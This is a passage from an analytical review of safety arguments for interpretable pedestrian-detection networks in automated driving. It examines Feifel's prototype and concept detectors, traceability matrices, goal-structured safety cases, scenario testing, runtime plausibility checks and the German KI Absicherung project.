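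The matrix links requirement 6 to the prototypes, but the height layer works directly on the latent representations and doesn't use the prototypes. An ordinary detector would meet this requirement too. In his dissertation, Feifel reduces the list to four requirements and drops numbers 4 and 6. His later network also adds a learned constant to the sum, so average similarity no longer has to mean 50%.

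### What a complete matrix leaves out

Feifel and colleagues call explicit traces and full coverage key factors for a conclusive safety argument. Their coverage is full only because they exclude the feature extraction. The parts in the matrix have about 1,300 learned parameters, while ResNet-50, the basis of CSPP's feature extraction, has more than 20 million. Feifel and colleagues consider the exclusion reasonable because learned features are the reason for using a neural network. That may be so, but many errors probably begin in the feature extraction. If it gives a person in a wheelchair the same kind of latent representation as a shopping trolley, CSPP will miss the person even if the prototypes and output layers work as required.

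The high-level requirement is also not a safety goal, because an interpretable latent space doesn't by itself prevent crashes the way warning a crew about low altitude does. A detector could meet all six low-level requirements and still miss every child. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite research showing that detectors are more likely to miss children and people with darker skin, and no requirement in the matrix would reveal this bias.

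Tracing a requirement to a parameter also proves less than tracing it to code. A reviewer can check the code that computes an aircraft's height by reading it, but no one can tell by reading a prototype's 256 numbers whether they describe a pedestrian's centre. The matrix shows which numbers a requirement depends on, but only tests can show that their values are right.

Feifel and colleagues accept much of this. They say the paper doesn't provide a complete safety argument, call their list of requirements non-exhaustive, and leave test cases with measurable results to future work.

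### What engineers could do with the parts

The decomposition can still help engineers analyse errors by separating causes that need different repairs. Suppose CSPP misses a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. If the latent representation at the person's centre is far from every prototype, the likely cause is the feature extraction or the training images. If it is close to one prototype but the total is too low, an engineer would look at the weights. The network may also have found the centre but predicted the wrong height, so that the box doesn't match the label and the evaluation counts a miss.

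An ordinary detector allows some of this analysis, because it also predicts the centre and the height separately. Prototypes mainly help with the other two cases, by providing fixed reference points for judging the latent representation.

Interpretable designs might help more if the requirements came from a safety goal, for example that the detector shall miss children no more often than adults at the same distance. For PPD, an engineer could turn this into a low-level requirement that children's latent representations shall be as similar to the prototypes as those of adults. A test with 300 children might contain only three misses, too few to compare miss rates, but it would provide 300 sets of similarity scores. Comparing an ordinary detector's confidence scores would work almost as well, though it wouldn't show which prototype fits children badly.

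All of this depends on the parts representing what engineers think they represent, and the perturbation tests on prototypes and the leakage in named concepts cast doubt on that. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether concept detectors remain meaningful when connected to other trained classifiers that use the same concepts. This test would suit a safety case because engineers expect a wheel-speed sensor to work with any control unit built for its signal, and a "leg" detector should meet the same standard.

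### The argument in the dissertation

Feifel's dissertation goes beyond the matrix and sets out a safety argument in goal structuring notation, a standard way of drawing claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. The top claim is that pedestrian detection is acceptably safe to operate. He supports it with three lines of argument:

- His evaluation and choice of checkpoint have reduced the risk of missing clearly visible pedestrians nearby. The evidence is the filtered miss rate.
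- PPD and CPD are interpretable because their prototypes or concepts separate pedestrians from everything else. The evidence is cluster quality and similar measures.
- ConDA carries over what a network has learned from synthetic images to real ones.

The last two are part of a broader claim that Feifel has reduced the risk of failures from functional insufficiencies. The diagram also has boxes for other detection errors, robustness and uncertainty, but he gives no evidence on these.

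The argument about nearby pedestrians doesn't need interpretability, because any detector with the same miss rate would support it equally well. The larger HRNet detector without prototypes comes very close to that rate. Feifel doesn't specify an acceptable miss rate, so a reader can't tell whether 0.92% is good enough.

In the argument about interpretability, Feifel treats the lack of interpretability as a functional insufficiency, like poor generalisation. But poor generalisation can make a detector miss a pedestrian, while opacity may not cause any misses and instead makes it harder for engineers to discover why one happened. Schwalbe's looser term "safety concern", meaning an underlying issue that may affect safety, fits opacity better. The argument would then need a further step, missing from the diagram, stating that engineers used the readable parts to find particular errors, fixed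 them and measured the improvement.

Schwalbe also expects evidence to come from a method that measures what the claim requires. It's unclear whether cluster quality meets this requirement, because Feifel hasn't shown that it predicts missed pedestrians.

ConDA's results include a miss rate of about 8% for clearly visible pedestrians nearby, which is far from "acceptably safe".

Large claims in the safety argument still lack evidence. Only 416 of the pedestrians in the validation images, or 14%, are nearby and clearly visible. Many of the others are far away, but some are mostly hidden behind parked cars and may be about to step into the road. Ghost detections also remain, and they can make a car brake suddenly for no reason.

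Feifel shows that ConDA finds the pedestrian an ordinary detector misses in the noisy street image at the start of his dissertation. He concludes in the caption that ConDA can overcome the lack of robustness. A single image can't show that, and his diagram lists robustness as unknown.

The car can trust the detector's confidence only if it matches how often the detector is right. Of all the boxes labeled as pedestrians with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should contain one. If only six in ten do, the planner will brake too often, or engineers will raise the confidence threshold and the detector will miss more pedestrians. Prototype distances don't solve this problem, because the network still has to convert them into a probability.

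Feifel calls his argument initial and restricts it to single images from one camera, although he thinks automated driving probably requires combining sensors and tracking people over time. Within these limits, the diagram is a useful plan for a safety case. The abstract's claim that interpretability "enables a safety argumentation" goes further than the evidence supports.

### Scenario tests, added explanations and runtime checks

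ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk is a known hazard, so engineers can stage the scene on a test track, simulate it and measure how often the car reacts in time. These tests give direct evidence about the car's behaviour, which neither a traceability matrix nor cluster quality can provide.

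Scenario tests are weakest against hazards that nobody has thought of. Interpretable parts could help by suggesting a possible cause for one error, which engineers could then test for elsewhere. For example, an engineer who saw the high values for "skin" on Losch's construction beacons could test other objects of that colour. But the labelled test images had revealed the original error, and the concepts only helped to explain it.

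Post-hoc methods can do similar work without changing the network. Schwalbe gives the example of a rule that anything the network recognises as a head must also belong to a person. Engineers first find out how the trained network represents heads, then test the rule on new images. If they found 1,000 head positions and the network assigned 30 of them to the background, the rule would fail in 3% of cases, and those images would be worth inspecting. CPD makes this easier because it already outputs a map of heads. But both approaches rely on the network's latent representations, so neither can reveal a head that the feature extraction has lost.

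Feifel and colleagues write that post-hoc analysis must still demonstrate that CSPP meets its requirements for the latent space, because a loss term doesn't guarantee the intended result. Interpretable design therefore doesn't replace this analysis, but it clarifies what the analysis has to check.

A car can also check its detections while driving. *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) describes three planned stages of this work. In the first, a separate model runs beside the detector and checks whether each detection is plausible. Because this model starts only when the detector reports something, it can catch false alarms but not missed pedestrians. Keser therefore plans to build the check into the network in the second stage and to compare several views of the same scene in the third. The paper also notes that existing explanation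 methods have trouble running in real time.

Interpretable design could be most valuable here. CPD's body-part map covers the whole image, so it could be used to warn the car of a head and legs even where the detector has drawn no box. Developers would have to add this check and measure how many false warnings it causes.

The map's value as a check on the detector would depend on how often both miss the same person. Suppose the detector misses 2% of nearby pedestrians and the map misses 5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss only 0.1% of pedestrians. But if the map also misses three quarters of the people the detector misses, because both branches depend on the same feature extraction, both would miss 1.5%. Lidar doesn't share that feature extraction, so comparing the camera's detections with lidar data is probably a more independent check, although it explains nothing about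 the network.

### KI Absicherung

The German economics ministry funded Feifel's 2021 paper through KI Absicherung, the project that also produced the SynPeDS images. The project aimed to make the safety of AI functions for highly automated driving provable, using pedestrian detection in single camera or lidar frames as its example. It planned to turn test results into evidence for an assurance case and to use the weaknesses found to improve the data and training.

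Interpretability was a small part of this plan. Schwalbe, who worked at the car-parts supplier Continental, lists twelve safety concerns in her overview of the project's background and methods. One is "incomprehensible behavior", and six concern data problems such as wrong labels, unrepresentative images and rare critical situations. An interpretable network might help engineers notice some of these problems, but it can't supply missing data, such as photographs of pedestrians in snow. She also mentions Losch's semantic bottlenecks as one of several design options, along with training constraints and better uncertainty estimates.

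The May 2023 overview doesn't present a complete proof of safety. Schwalbe concludes that the methods are highly diverse and that evidence is convincing only if the method is appropriate, applicable and known to work, and engineers document the results. Feifel writes in his dissertation that no safety concept for automated driving is widely accepted and that it is still unclear how to apply ISO 21448 to perception.

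### Evidence from vehicles in use

A safety case continues after a car goes on sale. The ISO/PAS 8800 chapter on operation covers collecting data in the field, regularly reviewing the assurance argument, and retraining and reapproving networks. In June 2026, ISO began work on a technical report about applying the specification to automotive use cases, which could provide a worked example for perception.

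Feifel's evidence and the evidence for the segmentation networks of Losch and Porta come entirely from recorded and rendered images. Data from cars in use would show whether readable parts help engineers find the causes of real errors, and whether engineers find them faster than with an ordinary network.

The traceability matrix also would not show the effects of retraining, because it lists layers and pieces of code but not parameter values. It would look the same after an update that moved every prototype, so engineers would have to repeat the tests behind each requirement before they could rely on the matrix for the new version.
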